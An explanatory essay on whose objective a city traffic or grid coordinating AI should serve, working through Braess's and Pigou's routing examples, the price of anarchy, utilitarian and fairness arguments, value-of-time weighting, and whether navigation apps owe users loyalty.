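# Whose objective should a city-scale coordinating AI serve when individuals and the collective conflict?

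## When the best choice for each person is not the best for the city

A coordinating AI is software that sets or steers many people's use of a shared network, such as roads, power or deliveries, toward a stated goal. Cities already run several kinds. Adaptive traffic signals adjust the length of green lights to suit the cars that sensors detect. Navigation apps recommend a route to each driver based on current traffic speeds. Demand-response programmes pay or direct electricity customers to use less power when supply is short, often by remotely turning down air conditioners or car chargers. Dispatch software matches taxis, couriers and ambulances to the people waiting for them.

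Each of these systems has an objective function, the quantity its designers set it to minimise or maximise. The choice of quantity matters even at a single junction. A controller that minimises the total delay of all cars may hold a quiet side street at red for as long as the main road is busy, while one that minimises the longest single wait will not. The consequences are harder to see across a whole road network, because every driver's route changes other people's travel times.

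Transport researchers compare two traffic patterns, the user equilibrium and the system optimum. In a user equilibrium, no driver can get there faster by switching routes if no one else does. The British researcher John Wardrop wrote in 1952 that "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and that any unused route would take longer. Traffic tends toward this pattern when commuters learn from experience and each tries to minimize their own travel time. The system optimum is the pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. Some drivers could still save time by switching routes, but each switch would add more time to other people's trips than it saved.

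Designers of route guidance have known about this choice for decades. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) reported that the guidance systems of the time could compute both the user equilibrium and the system optimum but favored the user equilibrium. Their developers treated the system optimum as a benchmark, since few drivers would accept a much slower route to benefit others.

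How much the two patterns differ, and who gains or loses from switching between them, depends on the roads. Three small cases each show a different conflict.

### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Suppose that 4,000 people drive from Start to End, through either A or B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same kinds of road in reverse order, so it takes 45 minutes to reach B and then T/100 minutes from B to End. Drivers split evenly, because any imbalance would make one route slower than the other. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

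Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 take this route, because even a completely full narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on the wide one. Everyone now spends 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a teaching page from HEGL at Heidelberg University. So nobody goes back, and every driver's trip is 15 minutes longer than it was before the link opened.

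If the city closes the link, it limits drivers' choices but leaves all 4,000 of them better off. The drivers don't have to follow instructions, because the 65-minute pattern is an equilibrium once the link is gone.

However, closing the link does not quite produce the system optimum. A coordinator able to choose every car's route would keep the link open and admit 500 drivers, who would take 45 minutes. The other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an overall average of 64.7. Whether a plan has losers can depend on the starting point. Everyone gains compared with the 80-minute jam, but compared with the closed link, 3,500 people lose two and a half minutes each so that 500 can gain 20.

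It is less clear how often real roads behave this way. The paradox depends on the amount of traffic. With the numbers above, the link helps when fewer than 3,000 people drive, hurts when between 3,000 and 9,000 do, and goes unused beyond that. Moreira and Zverovich (2026), in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, credit Pas and Principio (1997) with showing more generally that the paradox occurs only in an intermediate range of demand. They also cite Valiant and Roughgarden's proof that, at a suitable level of demand, a large random network probably contains a set of roads whose removal would speed up traffic.

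But planners rank city roads, from motorways down to local streets, so the roads are not random. When Moreira and Zverovich built such a ranking into Braess's network, the paradox became very rare in most of their simulations. In one setting, they assigned each road at random to one of ten classes, and each step down the ranking added 10 per cent to the travel time on an empty road. The chance that the paradox could arise at any level of traffic was at most 1.13 per cent. That figure is for one possible shortcut in a five-road network, and a large city has many possible shortcuts.

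Another reason for doubt is that the equilibrium model places all the cars on the roads at once and leaves out queues at junctions. Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, simulated moving vehicles on a two-by-three grid of streets with stop signs. Adding a path still increased the vehicles' average travel time, so the effect does not depend on those simplifications.

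Closing roads has sometimes improved traffic in practice. In Stuttgart in the 1960s, large investments in city-centre roads failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. Better data are available for New York, which closed Broadway to cars at Times Square and Herald Square in 2009. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010) compared taxi trips before and after the closure. Average speeds rose by 7 per cent in West Midtown, around the closure, and by 5 per cent in East Midtown, the control area. Northbound taxis gained most, speeding up by 17 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the control area. Southbound taxis slowed by 2 per cent, while those in the control area sped up by 3 per cent. Separate test drives on selected crosstown streets took 13 per cent longer than before.

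The net improvement was therefore small, and some drivers were worse off. Broadway is also not a pure case of Braess's paradox. The street cuts diagonally across Manhattan's grid, so its traffic needed a separate green light. Removing that signal phase gave Sixth Avenue 66 per cent more green time at Herald Square, and the New York City Department of Transportation credited the faster northbound trips to that change. The closure shows that a city can close a major road without slowing traffic overall, but signal timing explains much of the result.

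### New lines on a power grid

Power grids can suffer a related effect, even though current divides among the available lines according to their physical properties, not individual choices. When an operator strengthens one line, more power flows along it. Generators still supply the same amount and customers still use the same amount, so the extra flow has to circulate around a loop through other lines. This increases the load on lines where it runs in the same direction as the existing flow and reduces the load where it runs the other way. Strengthening one line can therefore overload a distant line that was already near its limit.

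Schäfer, Pesch and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Braess' Paradox in power grids*, produced the effect in a laboratory grid with two generators and two motors. Upgrading one line reduced the current on the line next to it but increased the current on the grid's most heavily loaded line, which was farther away. Witthaut and Timme (2013), in *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions*, calculated that a new line in a model grid raised the load on two connecting lines by 8.5 per cent without raising total losses. The added load left less margin before a line fails and customers lose power, which is a different harm from that of a traffic jam.

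The burden can also fall on someone else's equipment. Schäfer and colleagues simulated Germany's planned grid extensions and found that one project near Gütersloh, by the grid operator Amprion, increased flows along an entire corridor. Most of the lines in that corridor with no planned upgrade belonged to a different operator, Tennet.

### A gain that reaches only half the drivers

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simpler road problem in 1920. In a version with round numbers, 1,000 drivers can take a direct road or a longer one. The direct road takes 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it, and the longer road always takes 20. The direct road is never slower, so everyone uses it, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

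A coordinator can cut the average trip to 15 minutes by sending 500 drivers the long way. Their trip still takes 20 minutes, but the 500 who stay on the direct road now need only 10.

An even split is best because it equalizes the two roads' marginal cost, the total time that one more driver adds to a road. This is the driver's own trip plus the extra delay to everybody already there. On the direct road, the trip takes 20x minutes, and each extra car slows 1,000x drivers by a fiftieth of a minute, which adds another 20x. The marginal cost is therefore 40x, against a constant 20 on the longer road, where an extra car slows nobody. Moving a car off the direct road lowers the total as long as 40x exceeds 20, and the marginal costs are equal at x = ½.

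Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, give the general rule, which goes back to Beckmann and co-authors in the 1950s. For the usual kinds of travel-time curve, the system optimum is the user equilibrium that would result if drivers compared routes by their own travel time plus the delay they add for others. Congestion tolls apply this idea by charging drivers for the delay they cause.

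In Pigou's case, nobody is worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium, so the remaining conflict is over how to divide the gain. Half the drivers get all of it. Each of the others could save almost ten minutes by returning to the direct road, but if enough of them did, the gain would disappear.

### The detour example: some people lose so that more can gain

In the detour example, Pigou's second road takes 30 minutes instead of 20, which creates a harder problem. There are still 1,000 drivers, and the direct road still takes 20x minutes.

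Nobody would choose the 30-minute detour, because the direct road takes at most 20 minutes. At equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers take the direct road and each spends 20 minutes. But when the direct road is full, each car on it adds 40 minutes to total travel time, half of it borne by other drivers, while a car on the detour adds 30. A coordinator who minimises total travel time diverts cars until the time added by a car on the direct road, 40x, falls to 30 minutes, which happens at x = ¾. The optimum leaves 750 drivers on the direct road, where the trip takes 15 minutes, and sends 250 on the detour, where it takes 30.

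The total falls from 20,000 minutes to 18,750, and the average from 20 to 18.75. Under the plan, 750 people save 5 minutes each, 3,750 in all, and 250 people lose 10 minutes each, 2,500 in all. The plan achieves its net saving of 1,250 minutes only by making a quarter of the drivers worse off than if the coordinator had done nothing.

A diverted driver can complain that the trip takes 10 minutes longer than it did at equilibrium, and also that it takes 15 minutes longer than it does for others going to the same place. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of unfairness based on such comparisons. The driver also has a strong reason to disobey, since returning to the direct road would save almost 15 minutes. Jahn and colleagues assumed in their model that every driver follows the recommended route, and conceded that this was a relatively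 strong assumption. The assumption is hardest to justify where the system optimum requires the largest sacrifices from drivers.

In Braess's case, the city can justify closing the link to each driver by pointing to that driver's own travel time. In Pigou's, it can at least tell those on the longer road that they have lost nothing. Neither justification applies to the 250 people on the detour, so any argument for diverting them has to appeal to the interests of the other 750 or to something the 250 receive in return.

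### How much coordination can save

The price of anarchy is the total cost at user equilibrium divided by the total cost at the system optimum. A value of 1 means that a coordinator cannot improve on drivers' own choices.

| Case | Average at equilibrium (minutes) | Average at optimum (minutes) | Price of anarchy | Worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braess, link open | 80 | 64.7 | 1.24 | Nobody |
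| Pigou | 20 | 15 | 1.33 | Nobody |
| Detour example | 20 | 18.75 | 1.07 | 250 of 1,000 |

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, provided the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic. Pigou's case reaches this bound. In *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give a short proof that readers can follow without algebra.

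At equilibrium, each driver is already on the fastest route given current travel times. If those times stayed fixed, no rearrangement of drivers could lower the total, so the system optimum can beat the equilibrium only because travel times fall on the roads it relieves. The benefit on such a road is the number of minutes saved per car multiplied by the number of cars still using it. Removing a few cars saves few minutes, and removing most of them leaves few drivers to benefit. If travel time rises linearly with the number of cars, the benefit is greatest when half the cars are removed, which cuts the travel time by at most half. Half the cars then save at most half their time, so the benefit is at most one quarter of all the time drivers spent on that road at equilibrium. The same limit applies to every road, so total travel time at the optimum is at least three quarters of the equilibrium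 total, and the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

In Pigou's example, 500 cars save 10 minutes each, a total of 5,000 of the original 20,000 minutes, which is the maximum possible saving. In the detour example, 750 cars save 5 minutes each, or 3,750 minutes, but the other 250 cars' longer trips add 2,500, leaving a net saving of 1,250.

Pigou's simple example reaches the limit for a general reason. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech prove that, for any family of travel-time curves that includes constant ones, a two-road network like his is always the worst possible. A more complex street network therefore cannot raise the ratio, though steeper curves can. Transport planners commonly use a formula in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. If Pigou's direct road took 20x⁴ minutes, the optimum would put about 669 drivers on it at 4 minutes each and send 331 the long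 way at 20. The average would fall from 20 minutes to 9.3, a ratio of 2.15, which Correa and colleagues give as the maximum for curves of that degree. The ratio can grow without limit as curves get steeper, but Roughgarden and Tardos showed that total travel time at equilibrium never exceeds that of the best possible routing of twice as many drivers.

Ratios on realistic road networks are far below these extremes. Correa and colleagues cite computer studies in which the largest ratio was 1.15. They explain that much of any real trip is time the driver would spend even on an empty road, which no coordinator can save. In 2005, the average rush-hour trip in very large American urban areas took 1.48 times as long as the same trip on empty roads. If no single road were slowed by more than that factor, their formula would cap the ratio at about 1.21, even with fourth-power delays.

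A ratio of 1.15 means that perfect coordination would save 13 per cent of total travel time, which is a great deal of time in a large city. But the ratio does not indicate which drivers, if any, end up worse off. It is highest in Pigou's case, where nobody loses, and lowest in the detour example, where saving about 6 per cent of total travel time makes the trip 50 per cent longer for a quarter of drivers.

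There are five broad answers to whom a coordinating AI should serve in such a case. It can minimize total travel time, sending 250 people on the detour because a minute counts the same whoever spends it. It can serve the person using it, which leaves all 1,000 drivers on the direct road at 20 minutes each. It can minimize the total within limits on how much any person loses, giving up part of the saving when a plan would exceed those limits. It can minimize the total but pay the diverted drivers or send different people on the detour each day. Or the people affected can choose the objective it pursues.

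## The case for serving the total

The case for minimising total travel time begins with the premise that a minute of one person's time matters as much as a minute of anyone else's. In the detour example, the 250 diverted drivers lose 2,500 minutes in total, while the other 750 save 3,750. Leaving everyone on the direct road for the sake of the 250 would mean treating each of their minutes as worth at least one and a half of other people's.

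Governments already reason this way about roads. The US Department of Transportation, in *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016), tells analysts to value every minute saved equally. The department considered ignoring very small savings, which some research suggests may be worth almost nothing to the people who receive them. It decided against this because it found no persuasive evidence for where to set a threshold, and because every large change in travel time is made up of many small ones.

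A total is also easy to state and check, because anyone who doubts it can dispute the numbers used to calculate it. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a level crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each. At 1.52 people per car and $21.80 per person-hour, removing the wait is worth $403,155 over a 365-day year.

A fair plan can be much harder to compute than one that minimises total travel time. *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2025) discusses plans in which the coordinator cannot shorten anyone's trip without lengthening the trip of someone who already travels longer. Earlier researchers proved that finding such a plan is NP-hard even when delays rise linearly with traffic, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Standard optimisation can find the lowest total if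 the model treats traffic as a continuous flow, though that problem also becomes hard when the model tracks whole cars.

Minimising the total gives some protection against extreme inequality between drivers making the same journey. Moving a driver from a long route to a shorter one replaces a long trip with a short one but delays the other cars on the shorter route. On a busy road where travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, that added delay is never more than the short trip itself. The move therefore lowers the total whenever the long trip takes more than twice as long as the short one, so no such gap remains once the total is minimised. The detour example, with trips of 30 and 15 minutes, is exactly at this limit. The protection is weaker on small networks, where a single car makes a large difference. For those networks, Gollapudi and colleagues proved that the long trip takes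 at most three times as long as the short one if delays rise in a straight line, and their formula gives a limit of 31 times if delays grow with the fourth power of traffic.

### Choosing without knowing which driver one will be

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi offered a deeper reason for adding up. He modelled an impartial judgement as the choice of someone with "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". In the detour example, that person has a three-in-four chance of a 15-minute trip and a one-in-four chance of a 30-minute one. The expected trip is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 30 = 18.75 minutes, compared with a certain 20 minutes if the coordinator does nothing. Someone who cared only about expected travel time would choose the plan. Because the expected trip is the total divided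 by 1,000, the same person would favour the lowest total in any other case too.

Harsanyi also had an argument that does not need an imaginary chooser. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) set out its premises in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. To apply them to the detour example, suppose the coordinator draws 250 names at random each morning.

1. Before the draw, every driver expects 18.75 minutes instead of 20. If a prospect is better for everyone, it is better overall, so the lottery beats doing nothing. Philosophers call this premise ex-ante Pareto.
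2. After the draw, some particular 250 people take the detour. If two outcomes differ only in who has which trip, they are equally good, so every possible result of the draw is as good as every other.
3. A lottery among equally good results is exactly as good as any one of them. This follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

It follows that sending a particular 250 people on the detour, without a draw, is also better than doing nothing. Sending the same 250 every day would be just as good.

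Critics have attacked the premises that lead to that conclusion. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a lottery is fairer than a fixed list because it gives everybody a chance, which counts against step 3. Other critics reject step 1. They think it should count against a gamble that it is certain to leave 250 drivers worse off, even though it may look good to every driver beforehand.

Over a year, a daily draw and a fixed list save the same total time but distribute it very differently. With a fresh draw on each of 250 working days, the average driver saves a little over five hours. With a fixed list, 750 people save almost 21 hours each and the other 250 lose almost 42. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the equal chance is a way of thinking impartially, not a prediction about anyone's commute. That reply is fair, but it leaves a driver on the fixed list with only a moral reason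 to accept the plan, while a driver who faces the daily draw also has a selfish one.

In practice, detours usually fall on people who live in certain places and travel at certain hours, and on people who cooperate. *Routing in Mixed Transportation Systems for Mobility Equity* (2023) models cars that follow a system-wide routing plan alongside cars that do not, and the cars that follow the plan tend to have longer trips.

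### Whether harms add up evenly

The figure of 18.75 minutes settles the matter only if a 30-minute trip is exactly twice as bad as a 15-minute one. Harsanyi's theorems do not establish this. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that they show only that some measure of individual good must be added up, and that this measure need not be well-being itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, and conclude that the open question is what to add up.

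If the harm of a trip grows faster than its length, the best plan changes. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the minutes. Diverting 250 drivers then barely beats doing nothing, with an average harm of 394 against 400. If it grows with the cube, the same plan is worse than doing nothing. A coordinator that minimised total harm would still divert some drivers in both cases, but fewer of them:

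| Harm of a trip grows with | Drivers sent on the detour | Trip on the direct road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Its length | 250 | 15 |
| The square of its length | 134 | 17.3 |
| The cube of its length | 55 | 18.9 |
| The fourth power of its length | 0 | 20 |

So someone can accept all of Harsanyi's reasoning and still think 250 detours are too many. But sparing everyone a detour on these grounds is justified only if trips get worse very steeply as they get longer, so that a 30-minute trip is about five times as bad as a 20-minute one.

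Deadlines can produce curves that steep. A worker who leaves home 25 minutes before a shift is on time after a 20-minute trip and loses pay after a 30-minute one. Random detours make this worse, because a driver who must never be late has to allow 30 minutes every morning, even when the trip takes 15. For that driver, a guaranteed 20-minute trip is clearly better than an unpredictable one that averages 18.75 minutes. The US Department of Transportation recognises that travellers leave early in case of delay, but in 2016 it was not ready to recommend a routine way to value reliability. A coordinator could reduce the problem by announcing each day's assignments the night before.

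### One person's loss and another's gain

No driver in the detour example has an 18.75-minute trip. Some lose 10 minutes and others gain 5. The philosopher John Rawls made this the centre of his objection in 1971: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." An unpleasant hour at the dentist makes sense because the person who sits through it also avoids the toothache. Rawls thought utilitarians wrongly extend that reasoning to society, as though it were a single person. Robert Nozick added that a person used for others' benefit gets no larger good in return for the sacrifice.

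In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) give the utilitarian reply that the people who benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life. If the coordinator spares the 250, it leaves 750 others with trips five minutes longer than they need to be. A rule that no one may bear an uncompensated loss for others would give each person a veto that few people accept elsewhere. Taxes on high incomes, for example, impose a cost on one person to help another. The philosopher David Brink notes that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy.

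This is a good answer to anyone who claims a veto, but it defends the plain total less well. Taxes of that kind take from people who have more and give to people who need it, while the 250 diverted drivers may be no better off than the 750. A person can also reject a veto and still think that a 10-minute loss should count for more than two 5-minute gains.

The objection is harder to answer when each person's gain is tiny. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man in severe pain in a television station's transmitter room. The staff can help him only by interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most people would help him however large the audience. A routing plan might save 600 drivers six seconds each and delay one driver by 50 minutes. The plan saves ten minutes overall, but it still looks wrong.

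Derek Parfit answered by imagining the choice repeated. Suppose the coordinator makes this trade 601 times, with a different driver losing out each time. Each driver loses 50 minutes once and gains six seconds 600 times, which adds up to an hour, so everyone ends up ten minutes ahead. A rule against such trades would have left them all worse off. Chappell and Meissner argue that the trade must also be worthwhile when made only once, because its value does not depend on what the coordinator does on other days. A critic can reply that it does, because Parfit's version gives each driver a turn at losing. If the same driver lost every time, 600 people would gain an hour each and that driver would lose more than 500 hours.

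Critics also complain that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of well-being. Chappell and Meissner answer that a harm remains regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it, even when larger benefits to others outweigh it. A city that accepts this has a reason to record who gets the detours, although minimising the total does not require it.

### Vehicles, people, minutes and money

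So far, each vehicle has carried one person. Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 vehicles in the detour example are buses with 40 passengers each, and that a bus slows the road no more than a car. The total is 18,750 vehicle-minutes whether or not the 250 diverted vehicles include the buses. In person-minutes, the total is 27,800 if no vehicles are diverted, 30,450 if the diverted vehicles include all ten buses, and 24,600 if they are all cars. A coordinator that counts vehicles could therefore make the average traveller worse off while reporting an improvement.

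Counting people also changes how many drivers have to take the detour. Each car that leaves the direct road now speeds up 400 bus passengers, so the person-minute total is lowest when about 445 cars take the detour.

The US Department of Transportation tells analysts to convert vehicle-hours into person-hours using the average number of people per vehicle. That works for a whole road, but a coordinator choosing between vehicles needs to know how many people are in each one. If it multiplied every vehicle by the same average of 1.52 people, it would rank plans exactly as if it had counted vehicles.

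The department also values time spent walking or waiting outside a vehicle at twice the rate for ordinary local travel. On that scale, a plan that saves a motorist ten minutes but adds six to someone's wait at a bus stop does more harm than good. Signal timing involves the same trade-off at every junction.

The choice that matters most is whether to convert minutes into money at each person's own rate. A person's value of time is what they would pay to save a unit of travel time. Using it accounts for urgency, which a plain count of minutes ignores. A driver about to miss a flight will pay more to save ten minutes than one on the way to the shops. But people with more money will also pay more for the same urgency.

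Suppose half of the 1,000 drivers would pay $30 to save an hour and the other half, who earn a third as much, would pay $10. Each detour takes 15 minutes longer than the direct road under the original plan. The delay costs a higher earner $7.50 and a lower earner $2.50, so a coordinator minimising the total cost in dollars sends lower earners on detours first.

| Who takes the detour | Total minutes | Total in dollars |
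|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,000 | 6,667 |
| 250 higher earners | 18,750 | 6,875 |
| 250 lower earners | 18,750 | 5,625 |
| All 500 lower earners | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The cheapest plan in dollars sends every lower earner on the 30-minute detour and gives every higher earner a 10-minute trip. It saves no time compared with doing nothing. The entire $1,667 gain comes from shifting travel time from people who would pay more to avoid it to people who would pay less.

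Helsel, Pandey and Boyles (2020), in *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks*, give a smaller example. Two travellers reach a bottleneck together, and being late would cost the first 10 units of money and the second 9. The total cost is lowest if the second traveller waits. But the first has 100 units and the second has 30, so this plan costs the poorer traveller 30 per cent of their money to spare the richer one a loss of 10 per cent.

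A low willingness to pay is also poor evidence that someone has time to spare. Helsel and colleagues cite research on time poverty, which means not having enough time for rest and leisure after work, chores and commuting. About 3 per cent of unemployed single parents were time-poor, compared with 98 per cent of those with jobs. More than a quarter of those with jobs were also short of money.

Official practice partly avoids the problem. The US Department of Transportation prefers a single value of time for all incomes where rich and poor travellers use similar modes. It makes an exception for air and high-speed rail because air travellers have higher incomes. In 2016, it valued an hour of personal travel at $36.10 for those modes and $19.00 for other trips between cities.

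Another remedy is to keep each person's own value of time but give more weight to a poorer person's dollar. British Treasury guidance quoted in the Department for Transport's *Distributional Weight Analysis Review* allows analysts to do this if they also show the unweighted result. The US Office of Management and Budget introduced income-based weights in 2023, but the government has since withdrawn them. *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* defends such weights, arguing that unweighted analysis can fail to maximise welfare and can be highly inequitable. *Why Office of Management and Budget's Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that the weights heavily penalise higher-income households and could create substantial inefficiencies.

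In the example above, counting a lower earner's dollar three times exactly cancels the difference in income, so the coordinator goes back to minimising minutes. Treating everyone's minutes as equal therefore amounts to weighting dollars by income, which may be why it seems fairer than the money total.

### Whose costs enter the sum

Gollapudi and colleagues define the social cost of a routing plan as the combined travel time of all drivers. That sum excludes pedestrians, cyclists and the residents of the streets that receive the diverted cars. In the detour example, the plan saves a net 1,250 minutes by diverting 250 cars, or five minutes per diverted car, worth $1.82 at $21.80 an hour. If the noise, fumes and danger from each diverted car cost the people along the detour more than $1.82, the plan leaves the city as a whole worse off.

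Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, simulated about 19 million daily trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. In San Jose, residential streets carried 4 per cent of all vehicle miles when each driver took the fastest route, 5 per cent when the simulation minimised total travel time, and 11 per cent when it minimised total fuel. Minimising travel time cut delay on those streets from 62 vehicle-hours to 41, while minimising fuel raised it to 900 and doubled the share of schools near heavy traffic. Minimising travel time therefore did little damage to San Jose's residential streets, whereas minimising fuel, which sounds more public-spirited, did a great deal.

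The same simulation shows how leaving out a measure can make a plan look better than it is. Estimated highway accidents fell sharply under the fuel-minimising plan because it moved cars onto local roads, where Kuncheria and colleagues had not yet estimated accidents. Their framework also lists traffic on streets with many pedestrians and the stress that traffic causes pedestrians and cyclists, but they did not calculate either for the four cities they studied.

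The total can also leave out people who do not use the app. Suppose that half the drivers in the detour example follow an app and the other half always take the direct road. If the app minimises only its own users' total time, it diverts nobody and the jam remains. Minimising everyone's total time means diverting 250 of the app's 500 users. The average trip for all 500 then rises from 20 minutes to 22.5, while drivers who ignore the app arrive in 15, which gives users a reason to delete it. Dispatch companies are similarly tempted to present their own profit as a total for the whole system.

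### Winners who could compensate losers

Economists have tried to defend totals without deciding whose well-being matters more. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces the approach to a dispute over Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landlords. Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that this comparison was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks developed the idea that year, and it became known as the Kaldor-Hicks test.

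The detour plan passes the test. If everyone's time is worth $21.80 an hour, the 750 winners gain $1,362 in total and the 250 losers lose $908. If each winner paid $1.21, each loser could receive $3.63, enough to cover the ten lost minutes. Each winner would still be about 60 cents better off than at equilibrium, and no loser would be worse off.

But the test does not require anyone to compensate the losers. Kaldor treated actual compensation as a separate question, and without it the diverted drivers just arrive ten minutes later. One defence is that a city makes many such decisions, and each resident will gain from some and lose from others. Like a daily draw, this works only if the losses fall on different people over time, and people who live beside the only convenient detour will keep losing.

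The difference between being able to compensate the losers and actually doing so matters most when the test uses each person's own value of time. The plan that sends all 500 lower earners on the detour passes easily, because the higher earners gain $2,500 and the lower earners lose $833. The higher earners could cover that loss in full and keep two-thirds of their gain. Each lower earner would then receive $1.67 for the ten-minute delay, which is what they would have paid to avoid it. Without that payment, the plan still counts as an improvement, even though it takes 5,000 minutes a day from people with less money and gives them to people with more.

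## The case for serving the person who asked

A driver who asks a navigation app for the fastest way to work is asking about one trip. In the detour example, an app that minimised total travel time would give 250 drivers a route twice as long as the one they wanted. Someone can care about the city's total travel time and still think this is wrong, because the app is offered to each driver as help with their own journey.

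### Why an app might owe its user loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means that they exercise judgement on behalf of people who depend on them and must by law put those people's interests first. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering AI assistants can acquire the same duty. The company controls how the assistant behaves, and users come to rely on it without being able to protect themselves. The duty arises when the company undertakes to act for the user, which it can do through the design of its product even if the contract says otherwise. The company may not then put its own interests or anyone else's ahead of the user's, including those of the other 750 drivers in the detour example.

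Navigation fits this account only in part. Lange is writing about assistants that people use for months and trust with personal matters, and the duty becomes stricter as that dependence grows. A commuter may open the same app every morning for years, but usually has only a few minutes at stake. Lange also leaves open what a company owes its users when their interests conflict, as they do whenever two of them want the same road. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts from an objective function that combines the best interests of everyone the system serves. If all 1,000 drivers used one app, it could be loyal to them as a group in that sense and still send 250 of them the long way.

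A second argument is that drivers cannot tell when an app has slowed them down to help others. Someone on the detour knows that the trip took 30 minutes, but not that the direct road would have taken 15. Checking a rival app would help, but the driver would have to do it before every trip. Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even when it does no damage, just as a trustee who invests a client's money in her own venture is at fault even if the venture succeeds. By that standard, an app with a hidden second purpose wrongs its users even when it gives them the fastest route.

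That is a strong objection to secret sacrifices but a much weaker one to open requests. In *Achieving social routing via navigation apps*, Vosough and Roncoli (2024) tried open requests in Helsinki and Amsterdam. Their app showed drivers the fastest route next to a longer one that avoided school zones or certain neighbourhoods. It gave both travel times and explained the request, with messages such as "The City of Amsterdam kindly asks you to take this social route".

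Their results also bear on the more practical worry that people will abandon a service that works against them. In each scenario of a survey before the trial, at least 93 per cent of participants said they would accept some extra travel time. When 36 of them used the app, 47 per cent complied in Helsinki and 62 per cent in Amsterdam, where only eight people took part. Vosough and Roncoli cite an earlier field experiment in the Dutch city of Enschede in which 31 per cent complied.

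So a fair number of volunteers will give up a few minutes when someone asks them openly. But the detour in the example takes 100 per cent longer than the direct road. In survey research that Vosough and Roncoli review, 80 per cent of people accepted a route 10 per cent longer than the fastest, but willingness dropped markedly once the difference passed 30 per cent. Drivers can also lose trust for other reasons. In *Lessons in Cooperation* (2024), a driving-simulator study, 8 of 16 drivers said they would ignore at least some of the system's advice after losing trust in it, and inconsistent advice was one cause.

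Refusals shift the burden onto drivers who cooperate. At 47 per cent compliance, a coordinator would have to ask 532 drivers to take the detour to get 250 onto it, and the 282 who refused would have 15-minute trips. If disappointed users delete the app, the whole saving can disappear, because anyone on the detour is better off switching back until all 1,000 drivers are in the original jam.

A coordinator can plan for some refusals if enough users stay. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) simulated advice that accounted for how often drivers had complied before. Average travel time was within 2 per cent of that under perfect compliance, and well below that when drivers chose routes selfishly.

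The last argument concerns who has the right to choose. Residents can vote out a council that diverts traffic past their homes, or challenge it in court, but they have no such power over a navigation company. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google altered fewer than 2 per cent of trips in ten US cities to relieve congested roads, steering drivers to alternatives with similar travel times. A company could use the same method to impose much larger losses. But a company that is loyal to its users still makes such decisions, since sending every user down the fastest side street also affects the people who live there. Asking in the city's name, as the Amsterdam app did, addresses this worry better than loyalty alone.

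These arguments mostly fail for public traffic signals. Nobody relies on a signal to put their own trip first, and drivers cannot switch to a competitor's signals. A city also has a mandate to decide who waits, as long as the city, not its software supplier, sets the objective. Only the argument about detection still applies, because a driver at a red light cannot see whether the timing favours other streets. The city can reduce that problem by publishing the rule.

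### When loyal advice slows everyone down

If every driver follows loyal advice, the result is the user equilibrium, which wastes 1,250 minutes every morning in the detour example. A defender of loyalty can accept that loss in order to sacrifice nobody. Braess's case is harder to defend, because an adviser loyal to each driver separately fails all of them. All 4,000 drivers are sent through the new link and spend 80 minutes on a trip that could have taken each of them 65.

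Better information can even cause the waste. Suppose 250 drivers in the detour example take the long road out of habit, unaware that the direct one is faster. An app that serves each user recommends the direct road, they switch, and everyone else loses the time that their habit had saved. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models app users choosing between two routes. When they nearly always follow the advice, traffic approaches the user equilibrium, and a large share of app users is likely to make the network less efficient.

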